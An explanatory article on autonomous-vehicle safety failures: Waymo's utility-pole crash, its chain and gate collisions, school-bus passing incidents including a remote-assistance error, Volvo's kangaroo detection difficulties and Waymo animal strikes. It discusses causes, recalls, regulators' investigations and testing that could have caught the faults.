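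Several of the four conditions behind the crash were present together in the alley, so the crash was less of a coincidence than it may sound. All the alley's poles stood level with the road, and any passenger pickup there was likely to involve pulling over toward them. The low score is harder to explain, since utility poles are among the most common objects on American streets. Waymo left the field for the cause blank. The software may have misclassified the pole as one of the flexible plastic posts that separate some lanes, which have a similar outline and do little harm to a car, but no public evidence supports this.

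### What a test on poles would have shown

Waymo began installing new software on May 29, eight days after the crash, and finished on June 3. It also added hard road edges near poles to its map, and every car was using the new map by June 6. The damage score works only if the software recognizes that a pole is hard. Road edges can help when it doesn't, but only where someone has added them to the map.

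This kind of double protection improves safety but makes faults harder to find in testing. Where poles stand behind a mapped curb, a car will keep away from them even if every damage score is wrong, so even a thousand tests on such streets would not show whether the scores are right. To check the scores, engineers would have to delete the road edge from the map in simulation and see whether the car still avoids the pole. A test slice called "poles" would probably have missed the fault unless it included pullovers near poles with no mapped road edge.

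*The Waymo utility pole crash* asks how such a low damage score could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo has not answered publicly. It could have looked for the error by replaying recorded drives and listing every utility pole that received a low damage score, without staging any pullovers. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so Waymo had more than two years of drives to check, though the faulty scores may have started later.

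### Gates and chains under investigation

NHTSA was already investigating Waymo when the car hit the pole. Its Office of Defects Investigation had opened the case on May 13 with a notice, *ODI Resume* (2024), that cites 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. Some were collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. In others, cars drove in opposing lanes or entered construction zones. Ten days later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) added nine more incidents, including the pole crash, and stated that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid."

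Seven of the listed incidents were collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo later told NHTSA about nine more, the last in December 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and attributes the collisions either to how the software detected the barrier or to how it responded. Waymo does not say how many collisions had each cause. Individual crash reports help a little to distinguish the two causes, because chains, gates and barrier arms seem to lead to different mistakes.

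### Why a chain is hard to detect

Lidar sends out separate laser pulses, and a thin object can fall between them. If the pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and vertically, they land about 4.2 inches apart at 100 feet. At that distance, a pole one foot wide and ten feet tall would reflect about 82 pulses, while a chain one inch thick across a 12-foot driveway would reflect only about eight.

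For every pulse that hits the chain, dozens pass above or below it and reflect off the ground or objects behind it. Software normally treats those pulses as evidence that the way is clear. It may also discard small, scattered groups of points so that the car doesn't brake for rain or exhaust fumes.

Chains are hard to detect with cameras too. At 100 feet, a camera with 4,000 pixels across an 80-degree view would show this chain as a line about two pixels thick. Detection is also harder for software that draws boxes around objects, because a box around a sagging chain contains mostly pavement.

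Distance does not explain the slowest collisions. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* on a May 2024 collision in Tempe describes a car turning into a university parking lot and touching a chain across the entrance at 3 mph. Even at 5 mph, a car braking at 0.5 g stops in less than two feet. At ten feet, with a clear view, the lidar in this example would get around 800 reflections from the chain. So the sensors probably recorded the chain in time. The software may have filtered it out, treated the space between two posts as an opening, or detected the chain but given it a low damage score, as it did with the pole.

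Darkness is not a full explanation either. The Tempe collision happened at 8:25 in the morning, and lidar supplies its own light.

### Why a gate is hard even when the car detects it

A gate is an obstacle when closed and part of the road when open, and Waymo has reported collisions with gates that were moving between the two. In October 2023, a Waymo car leaving a high school parking lot in Phoenix at 19 mph hit a closing automatic gate with its passenger-side mirror and sensors, according to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Waymo reported a similar collision at 8 mph in Los Angeles in February 2024. In August 2024, according to Waymo, a car was approaching an open gate in Scottsdale when the gate began to close and struck both passenger-side doors.

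In all three cases the gate hit the side of the car, as one would expect if the software treated a moving gate as stationary. A car traveling at 8 mph, 60 feet from a gate, needs about five seconds to reach the opening and another second and a half to get through. A sliding gate that closes at one foot per second will move more than six feet in that time. If the car had four feet to spare on that side when the planner checked, the gate will hit it before it is through. In this example, the detector works correctly but the software fails to predict the gate's movement.

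In December 2024, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm. The arm rose to let another vehicle through, and Waymo reported that its own car then tried to proceed and hit the arm. The car had detected the arm, since it stopped for it, but its software seems not to have accounted for the fact that an arm often rises for one vehicle at a time. People learn this from parking garages, and the arm's shape and position don't show it.

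NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) classifies gates and chains that control traffic on private property as traffic control devices, the same category as signs and signals. A car that steers around the end of a chain avoids a collision but still enters a lot that the owner has closed. A test that counts only collisions would not record this as a failure.

### Why the pole recall did not settle the matter

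Waymo filed the pole recall on June 10, 2024, and NHTSA sent its second request the next day. The agency asked how Waymo detected gated properties and how it handled traffic control devices moved after the company had mapped them. It also asked for every related test and simulation, with the results.

The pole remedy did not suit barriers. A hard road edge on the map would permanently close a driveway that is open all day, and a map cannot be updated every time an owner hangs a chain at night and takes it down in the morning. A higher damage score helps only if the software has detected the barrier and predicts contact with it. In Scottsdale, two months after Waymo finished the pole remedy, the gate was still open as the car approached. Waymo had also limited its software change to poles and "pole-like permanent objects."

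Waymo did not need the pole crash to alert it to the problem with barriers. By its own account, its internal safety processes had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement, and software updates were in progress when NHTSA began its investigation. The dates show how much longer that work took:

| | Pole | Chains and gates |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | May 21, 2024 | 16, from December 4, 2022 to December 11, 2024 |
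| Release of the software fix | May 29, 2024 | November 7, 2024 |
| All cars updated | June 6, 2024 | December 26, 2024 |
| Waymo's safety board decides on a recall | June 5, 2024 | May 1, 2025 |
| Recall report filed | June 10, 2024 | May 12, 2025 |

Waymo took 16 days to correct every car after the pole crash. The fix for chains and gates took just over two years from the first collision on NHTSA's list. Some of that difference is reasonable, because the pole crash had a narrow cause, while the barrier fix probably required changes to detection, prediction and planning over several releases. Low speeds and the absence of injuries may also have made the barrier fix less urgent.

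The delay in filing is harder to justify on technical grounds. Every car had the new software by December 26, 2024, but the public didn't get a recall report until four and a half months later. The five-day filing deadline starts only when a manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists, and the manufacturer largely controls when it does so. Waymo said the recall was meant to fulfill its reporting obligations, and mentioned continuing discussions with NHTSA about how to compare the risks of autonomous vehicles.

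### After the fix

Waymo told NHTSA that the November 2024 release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting chains and gates, but gave no figures. The last of the 16 collisions happened while Waymo was still installing the update, and the company did not say which version that car was running.

Waymo's cars have had at least eight more such collisions since every car received the update, half of them with chains. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) describes a car that turned into a Phoenix parking lot in April 2025 and hit a chain across the entrance at 5 mph. Waymo learned of the damage to the chain only on June 26, after it had filed the recall. It also reported chain collisions in Tempe in May, Los Angeles in June and Austin in September. Waymo said the Austin collision happened in daylight at 8 mph.

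Waymo's reports describe the other four, which involved gates or barrier arms. In April 2025, a car in Atlanta waited behind another at a barrier and hit the arm after the first car had gone through. In July, a car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed arm and then drove slowly into it. In November, a car in Atlanta stopped at a closed gate and crept forward just as the gate swung open toward it. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) describes a car in Scottsdale that followed an SUV through a parking lot entrance in June 2026 as the barrier arms came down.

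These collisions show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but it may have helped a good deal. NHTSA estimated Waymo's fleet at 444 vehicles when it opened the investigation, and reported that a 2026 recall over construction zones covered 3,871. If each car still hit barriers as often as in 2024, there should have been far more collisions. However, eight is only a minimum, and NHTSA changed the reporting threshold for minor crashes in June 2025, so nobody can calculate a reliable rate from these reports.

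NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 without further action. Shepardson (2025), in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, reports that the agency cited the two recalls and its own analysis of the data. By then NHTSA had counted 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to the CarComplaints article *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Those totals cover every behavior under investigation, so they do not show how many cars hit a gate or chain.

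### Was "fixed obstacle" too broad a category?

Waymo has not disclosed how it categorized its tests. If it grouped poles, walls, parked cars, gates and chains together as fixed obstacles, the score would have depended mostly on the common ones. NHTSA began with a similarly broad group, "stationary and semi-stationary objects," but its analysts later split that group up.

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), an NHTSA presentation, categorizes crashes that companies reported between July 2021 and June 2025. In 106 of them, a car with no safety driver hit something head-on while its driving system was engaged. Chains, cables and ropes were a factor in about 12% of these and automatic gate arms in about 10%, or roughly 24 crashes in total. Parked vehicles accounted for three. The presentation does not include how often the cars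 encountered each object, but a robotaxi in a city passes parked cars constantly and chains only occasionally, so the failure rate per encounter must have been much higher for chains and gate arms.

Even "gate" is too broad, because a car can pass a test with a closed gate and fail with a closing one. A more useful set of tests would separate the situations by what the software has to get right:

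| Situation | What the software has to get right | Condition the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pole level with the road | How much harm contact would do | A pullover, with no road edge on the map |
| Chain between two posts | That the gap is closed | Different heights, thicknesses and backgrounds |
| Gate that starts to close | Where the gate will be when the car arrives | An open gate at the start of the run |
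| Barrier arm that rises for another vehicle | Whether the arm will stay up | A vehicle ahead, and an arm that comes down behind it |

These tests are inexpensive. A developer could hang a chain across a closed course in an afternoon, and the fault in several of these collisions appeared at walking pace. Reversing near poles is also worth testing. Waymo reported that one of its cars in Phoenix backed into a pole at 1 mph in June 2026 while parking, after it had stopped to let a passenger out.

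Each test also needs a matching run in which the car should keep going, such as two posts with no chain between them or a gate that stays open. Without those runs, software that refuses to drive between any two posts would get a perfect score, even though it couldn't take passengers into a parking lot with posts on either side of the entrance.

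## Waymo and stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus while children were getting off. The bus's red lights were flashing, and its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side, was extended. By the following January, school districts in Atlanta and Austin had recorded more than 30 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses. Some happened after Waymo had updated its software and filed a recall. None is known to have caused a collision.

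### A vehicle that is also a traffic signal

A driver may pass a school bus that is parked with its lights off, but traffic must stop once the bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that every state applies this rule to cars in both directions on a two-lane road with no median. State rules differ for four-lane roads and roads with a median.

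Even after a detector labels a school bus correctly, the software therefore still has to recognize the bus's signals, apply the state's law to the layout of the road, and keep the car stopped until the bus has finished loading or unloading. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) classifies the signs and signals on a school bus as traffic control devices, the same category the agency used for gates and chains. NHTSA also asked Waymo about cars that pass a bus just before or after loading, for example as the stop arm begins to extend.

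A test slice called "school buses" would mix scenes where the car should drive past the bus with scenes where it must not. A car that always waited behind a stopped bus would never pass one illegally, but it could wait for hours behind a parked one.

### Atlanta and the cause Waymo identified

The Atlanta car came out of a side street on the right of the bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it stopped, then steered right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front and drove down the road along the bus's left side. It passed close to the children and went by the stop arm and the crossing control arm, a bar that keeps children from walking too close to the front of the bus.

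NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, on October 17 after seeing a media report of the incident. The agency knew of only that one case but thought it very likely that there had been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed to recall 3,067 vehicles. Its software has features that keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles," which include city buses and school buses. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. When a car was stopped or stopping for a school bus, the new software could wrongly classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the way, even though the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

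The features had been there before without causing this behavior. The new prediction method may well have been better on average, but it gave an old rule a wrong input. A test of the prediction stage alone could easily have missed the fault, as could a test of the whole car that ended once the car had stopped for the bus. Engineers had to let the run continue until the stop arm went back in to catch it.

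The summer school break probably made the fault harder to find on the road. Waymo released the software a day after Austin's schools reopened, so any test cars on the road in the preceding weeks would have encountered few buses loading children. Simulations based on drives from the previous school year could have tested those encounters, but Waymo's report does not describe its testing before the August release.

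Waymo installed the software on most of its fleet in mid-September. The first event it later traced to the fault was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The date matches that of the Atlanta incident, but Waymo gives no location, and NHTSA describes the Atlanta car as having stopped. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. On October 30 a company safety committee approved an urgent update, which Waymo installed between November 5 and November 17.

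### More than one kind of failure

Waymo's stated cause explains why a car would stop or slow and then leave too early. But some cars filmed by cameras on Austin school buses drove past the first of a bus's two stop arms and then stopped abruptly beside the bus, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Others stopped briefly and then went around the bus. Children were visible in six of the 19 videos.

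Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on automated vehicles for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recall's explanation does not match the footage, because many of the cars did not visibly slow down or stop. Koopman also points out that a loading bus is stationary, so a car has no reason to get out of its way.

A car that stops beside the bus has probably recognized the signals too late. This failure of perception or planning occurs before holding up the bus becomes an issue. The Atlanta incident may also have involved perception. Waymo said the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to the TechCrunch article *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. That is plausible from a side street on the right of the bus, since the stop arm is on the left. But the car was close to the crossing control arm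 and children leaving the bus, and either should have been a reason to wait.

Waymo told NHTSA that the November update also included "other enhancements" to how its cars behave around school buses. It did not describe them, but the mention suggests that Waymo's engineers had found more than one thing to improve.

### Why the counts and dates differ

Each published count covers a different period or a different kind of incident:

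| Count | What it covers | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Citations from September 25 to November 14, 2025, that Waymo linked to the recalled fault | Waymo |
| 19 | Violations in Austin from August 19 to November 14, 2025 | Austin school district |
| 24 | Violations in Austin up to mid-January 2026 | Austin school district |
| 9 | Violations in Atlanta from May 2025 to January 2026 | Atlanta school district |
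| 8 | Austin citations listed in NHTSA's recall query of November 2026 | NHTSA |

Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* lists the dates of the 19 Austin cases, and School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* gives the total of 24. Blad gives the Atlanta figure but puts the Austin total at 23 in late January, one fewer than the district had announced two weeks earlier. News reports in November 2026 still gave 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta, which appear to be older totals.

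At least seven of Austin's first 19 cases are missing from Waymo's 12. Some probably happened too early for the recalled fault to be the cause. The district's videos go back to the first week of classes in August, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Most of the fleet did not have the faulty release until about a month later. A few cars may have received it sooner, but if the cars in those early cases had not, something else was the cause, and correcting the priority rule would not have prevented them.

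A dispute over whether the update worked centered on five of the 19 incidents. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated November 20, Austin ISD complained that the five had occurred after Waymo assured the school district on November 5 that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

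All five happened by November 14, and Waymo did not finish installing the update until November 17, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. These cases are poor evidence that the update failed, though they show that Waymo reassured the district too soon. The five more cases that Austin recorded between mid-November and mid-January are better evidence. In one, on December 19, a car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the bus.

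Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on Tuesday, December 2, and the company announced it that Friday. *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a copy of NHTSA's listing, says the agency received the report on December 8. The published version is dated December 10 and may be a corrected one. NHTSA made the recall public on December 11, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

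NHTSA had been pressing Waymo before the decision. In a November 24 email, the head of the agency's defects office asked whether Waymo had a software fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025).

### January 12, 2026: the wrong answer from Michigan

The clearest account of any of these incidents is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report released on March 3. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider.

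An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which humans advise driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the reply came, a fourth car passed the bus, this time in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, the Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

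The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates this report. The NTSB established that the agent gave a wrong answer, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the full report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028.

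The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, or why the software was unsure about a bus in daylight. If the agent saw a still image, the lights might have been between flashes, but that would not explain why the agent missed two extended stop arms.

The January 12 incident also differs from the fault that led to Waymo's recall. The preliminary report gives no indication that the software classified the car as blocking the bus. The car could therefore have passed the bus that morning even if Waymo's correction to the priority rule worked as intended.

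### Human help as a safeguard

Remote assistance is useful only if the software requests help at the right times and the human responds correctly. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company uses remote operators when a car encounters a situation it cannot handle. The operators therefore see difficult scenes, where their error rate may be higher than on ordinary ones.

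If a fleet meets 5,000 school buses loading children and the software refers 2% of them to agents as uncertain, the agents would have 100 questions to answer. Even if they were right 97% of the time, they would get three wrong, and each wrong answer could send a car past children.

A wrong "No" from an agent is also far more dangerous than a wrong "Yes," because the car may hit a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" leaves it waiting behind a parked bus until somebody corrects the error. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm a "No," or have the car stay put as long as its own cameras detect a stop arm. The SAE definition cited by the NTSB describes remote assistance as information or advice, so the software was still driving and did not have to follow the agent's answer. It is unknown whether the software checked that answer against its own sensor data.

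Engineers can test both parts of this safeguard before release. They can show agents recorded scenes of active and inactive buses, on the same screens and with the same time limits as in service, and count the wrong answers. They can also feed wrong answers to the software in simulation and see whether the car moves, since a simulator that always supplies the correct answer would not reproduce the failure of January 12.

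### Did the remedy work?

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on November 6, 2026, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. The agency kept the total confidential. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

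NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the update shows that the remedy did not end the problem, but not that it had no effect, because the period after the update was much longer. Austin's schools had been open for about 13 weeks before November 17, and perhaps 35 more school weeks passed before the query opened. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, an unchanged weekly rate would put about 73% of the incidents after the update. Even if the rate had fallen by half, the share would be about 57%.

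Austin's school district recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the update was complete, then five in eight weeks, or about one per school week if holidays took up three of those weeks. These numbers are so small that the drop could easily be chance.

Waymo has stronger evidence for the months since. It says it has made significant improvements and has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this claim. The last publicly reported case in Austin was on March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Roughly 20 school weeks passed between that date and the recall query. If violations had continued at one a week, 20 weeks with none would be extremely unlikely by chance.

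If the claim is complete, Waymo has probably fixed most of the problem in Austin, but with changes it made after the recall. Citations also miss some violations because they depend on a camera or a witness. The first event that Waymo traced to the recalled fault did not lead to a citation. Austin's cameras make it unusually good at catching violations, so a lack of citations elsewhere is weaker evidence that no violations occurred.

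### The claim to outperform human drivers

Waymo has said since December 2025 that its cars handle school buses better than people do. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company credited this performance to the November update. In January, Peña said Waymo's cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that none of the incidents had involved a collision.

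Human drivers set a low standard. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passings a year in the United States, and five human drivers passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. To support its claim, Waymo would need to publish how often its cars illegally pass a loading bus per bus encountered, along with the same rate for human drivers. It does not appear to have published either figure. In December 2025, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would supply the missing denominator for Waymo's rate.

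Waymo has also pointed out that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a 68% lower overall crash rate. Both figures matter, but neither measures whether the cars stop for school buses.

Critics have compared Waymo with human drivers by violations per vehicle. Koopman divides Austin's 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 cars to get 12%, compared with roughly 1% for human drivers. School Transportation News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* gives rates of one in four Waymo cars and one in 263 ordinary vehicles, a 65-fold difference. The two Waymo estimates differ because they are based on different fleet sizes.

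Both comparisons are probably unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi spends far more time on the road than a private car. If it meets ten times as many loading buses, the gap in Koopman's figures almost disappears, and the gap in the other comparison shrinks to about 6.5 times. The available figures are some evidence against Waymo's claim for the autumn of 2025, but not enough to confirm or refute it, and they provide little evidence of how its cars have performed since March 2026.

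Koopman also compares repeat violations, a measure that does not depend on mileage. An Austin school police official said that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo's fleet had 24 violations by mid-January.

### Testing the fix, and what to do in the meantime

Replaying only the incidents behind a recall tests whether a developer has fixed the known fault, but it can miss others. Waymo told NHTSA that it had successfully validated the November update, but did not say on which scenes. To find the other failures, its engineers would have needed a test set of scenes with loading school buses that included approaches from a side street, oncoming lanes on wide roads, other drivers passing the bus, and wrong advice from remote assistance. They would also have needed to rerun those tests on every later release, since the August update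 broke behavior that had apparently worked before.

The slice would also have to be large. Showing that a car fails less than once in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 varied scenes with no failures. Waymo could have built many of these scenes from its own recordings, since its cars meet many school buses each week. It also began collecting data on light patterns with the Austin district's buses, which suggests that it considered recognizing the signals part of the problem.

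Until the fix was proven, Waymo could have kept its cars away from stopped school buses. The Austin ISD letter demanded that it stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo refused. Stopping then would have suspended service during both rush hours and shifted some riders to human drivers, who also pass school buses. Koopman proposes treating loading buses as outside the operational design domain and suggests less disruptive ways to do so, such as routing cars around scheduled bus stops at pickup times or putting safety drivers back in the cars that operate near them. The district publishes its stops and has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, so Waymo could have avoided many of the buses without recognizing their signals.

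## Kangaroos and other animals

By June 2017, Volvo had studied kangaroos for 18 months and still could not detect them reliably on the road. Volvo found this problem during development, whereas Waymo and Cruise learned of most of theirs from incidents on public streets.

Some headlines made the system sound more advanced than it was, such as the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). Volvo was working on automatic emergency braking for cars with human drivers. When it announced the research in 2015, the company said the technology was not meant to take responsibility away from drivers. The car would warn an inattentive driver and then brake hard if necessary.

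### What Volvo expected

In February 2013, a Volvo manager visiting Adelaide said the company's Animal Detection system, then a prototype, would "of course" be able to detect kangaroos. According to GoAuto's *Volvo readying roo recognition* (2013), he thought the system would only need calibration to recognize Australian species.

Martin Magnusson, a Volvo safety engineer, was more cautious in CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*, published before late 2014. He said the first version would focus on moose, cows and other large animals, because they cause the worst injuries to people in the car. Kangaroos would come later, and Volvo would have to collect the data in Australia. He also foresaw the difficulty with hopping, noting that pedestrians stay on the ground but image-processing software has to allow for an animal that jumps.

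The kangaroo problem later became a stock example of an unexpected situation. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020), a blog post on safety assurance, describes it as one that Volvo's designers "had not necessarily anticipated." At least one of them had anticipated it, but it was still not easy to solve.

In 2015, Volvo sent a team to film kangaroos at the Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve near Canberra to develop a system that would use radar and a camera to brake for them at highway speeds. Two years later, David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told ABC News that a kangaroo in mid-air "actually looks like it's further away, then it lands and it looks closer." ITS International explains that the cars judged an object's distance using the ground as a reference point. Another problem, Pickett said, is that a kangaroo has a different shape when it sits,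 stands and moves (quoted in Matthews, 2017).

### How a hop can change the estimated distance

A single camera does not measure distance directly. On a flat road, software can estimate it from the point where an object touches the ground, because a nearer point appears lower in the image. The formula is

distance = focal length × camera height ÷ pixels below the horizon

with the focal length measured in pixels. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the camera is 1.4 meters above the road. The feet of an animal standing 30 meters away will appear 1,000 × 1.4 ÷ 30 = 46.7 pixels below the horizon, and the formula will turn that back into 30 meters.

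If the animal's feet are half a meter off the ground, they are only 0.9 meters below the camera. They appear 1,000 × 0.9 ÷ 30 = 30 pixels below the horizon. The software still assumes that they are on the road, so it calculates 1,000 × 1.4 ÷ 30 = 46.7 meters. The error grows quickly with the height of the hop:

| Height of feet | Pixels below the horizon | Estimated distance (true distance 30 m) |
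|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 46.7 | 30.0 m |
| 0.25 m | 38.3 | 36.5 m |
| 0.5 m | 30.0 | 46.7 m |
| 1 m | 13.3 | 105 m |

The software also gets the closing speed wrong. Suppose a car is traveling at 60 mph and a kangaroo 60 meters ahead jumps half a meter into the air, which takes about a third of a second. The true gap shrinks to 51 meters, but the software's estimate rises to 79 meters, as if the animal were moving away. When the kangaroo lands a third of a second later, the estimate falls to 42 meters, which implies the gap is closing at about 250 mph. A program that smooths out sudden changes might treat both readings as noise and delay braking.

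Volvo did not publish its algorithm, so this example only illustrates the principle. Volvo's system also had radar, which should have been able to correct the camera's distance estimate. Pickett's comments do not explain why it didn't. The software may have been unable to match a radar echo at 30 meters with an object that the camera placed at 47 meters, and so treated them as two objects.

### Did a product on sale fail?

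Volvo was already selling a related feature. Matthews names the 2017 S90 and XC90 as models with Large Animal Detection, a system for detecting deer, elk and caribou. It is unclear whether the problem Pickett described was in the software on those cars, a prototype or both.

Volvo Cars' S90 manual, *Detecting obstructions with City Safety*, gives moose and horses as examples of large animals. According to the manual, the system needs a direct side view of the animal, with a clear outline and a normal pattern of movement, and may not detect large animals that are running or moving quickly. A hopping kangaroo was therefore outside the feature's stated limits. The 2017 reports describe no crash caused by the problem and no recall.

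Independent tests of how production cars respond to animals are hard to find, so carmakers' documents are the main evidence of what the cars can do now. Volvo Cars currently warns that braking for large animals is less effective at low speeds and that darkness or poor visibility can disable some warnings. The limit in poor light is serious in Australia, because kangaroos are most active around sunrise and sunset. Volvo Cars' Australian manual for the EX30, *Detection of surroundings and traffic*, lists the size and speed of animals among the things that can prevent accurate identification, but does not mention kangaroos.

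In August 2026, Volvo Cars announced an alert that warns drivers when another car has detected a large animal on or near the road ahead. The alert could help even if the driver's own car cannot yet detect the animal, but only if the other car recognizes it. Volvo listed Europe, the United States and Canada as markets for the alert, but not Australia.

### A dog that Waymo's software detected

Around midday on May 21, 2023, a Waymo car in San Francisco hit and killed a small dog that ran out from behind a parked vehicle. The car was driving itself at about 23 mph, with a safety driver behind the wheel. *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’* (Guzman, 2023) reports that the software had correctly identified the dog, according to Waymo, but the safety driver could not see it. *Alphabet-backed Waymo self-driving car kills dog in ‘unavoidable’ accident* (Dixit, 2023) notes that neither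 the software nor the driver braked.

Detecting an object does not prevent a collision if the car has too little time to act. If a dog running at 15 mph emerges five feet from a car's path, it will be in front of the car in less than a quarter of a second. Even if the car brakes firmly at once, it will slow by only 3 or 4 mph before the collision.

Waymo reconstructed the crash in simulation and concluded that it was unavoidable. The company compared its software with a model of a human driver who is always attentive. That standard is demanding for a person, but a car's roof sensors may be able to detect a dog before someone in the driver's seat could see it. Outsiders would need to know how long before impact the software detected the dog, and where it predicted the dog would go, to judge whether it could have done better. Waymo did not give Guzman either piece of information.

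A developer can also decide that a car should not avoid an animal. Swerving can be more dangerous than hitting it, and GoAuto cites an Australian study of crashes from 1990 to 1997 in which 42% of animal-related road deaths involved a driver taking evasive action. Australia's National Roads and Motorists' Association (NRMA) advises drivers to brake for kangaroos but not to swerve. Magnusson told CarAdvice that cats and dogs were not a priority for Volvo because hitting one does not endanger the people in the car. A test that counts every struck animal as a detection failure would confuse these decisions with real errors. Engineers should record separately whether the software detected the animal, whether the car had time to stop, and what action the planner selected.

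### A cat under a parked robotaxi

Shortly before midnight on October 27, 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco ran over Kit Kat, a cat who lived at a corner store on 16th Street. The car had stopped to pick up passengers. Waymo said the cat had "darted" under the car as it was pulling away, but Mission Local (2025) reports that security video shows him underneath, near the front right tire, for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched in front of the car to coax him out. When she backed away, the car drove off and a rear tire hit him.

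Waymo told The New York Times that its cars have no sensors underneath (*How Kit Kat Was Killed*, 2025). The company pointed out that human drivers cannot see under their cars either. But two witnesses told Mission Local that Kit Kat sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds before he went under it. Waymo says its cars have no blind spots around them, so the sensors very likely had a view of him then. Waymo has not said whether the software detected him.

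Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics center at George Mason University, told Mission Local that autonomous vehicles lose track of anything that goes under them because they "don't have a memory." That is too strong as a general claim, since Cruise's software kept predicting the movement of the front of a bus after the front had disappeared from view. But many trackers keep track of a lost object only briefly. ByteTrack does so for one second, which would have been far too short for a cat who stayed under the car for 25 seconds.

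The woman in front of the car was another clue that there was a problem. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars are good at predicting what a passerby will do, but that the software probably could not work out that a person looking under the car might mean something was wrong. Waymo said the car left once she was out of its path. A human driver might have asked her what was wrong, although some would have missed her or driven off anyway.

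Waymo could put sensors under the car to detect the animal directly. A cheaper option is a rule that keeps a stopped car in place, or has it contact remote assistance, if an animal or small child disappears beside the bumper and does not come out again. Engineers could easily test either option on a closed course by pulling a stuffed animal under a stopped car, leaving it there for 30 seconds and letting the car try to depart. The test would need to continue after the object disappears from view to reveal the problem.

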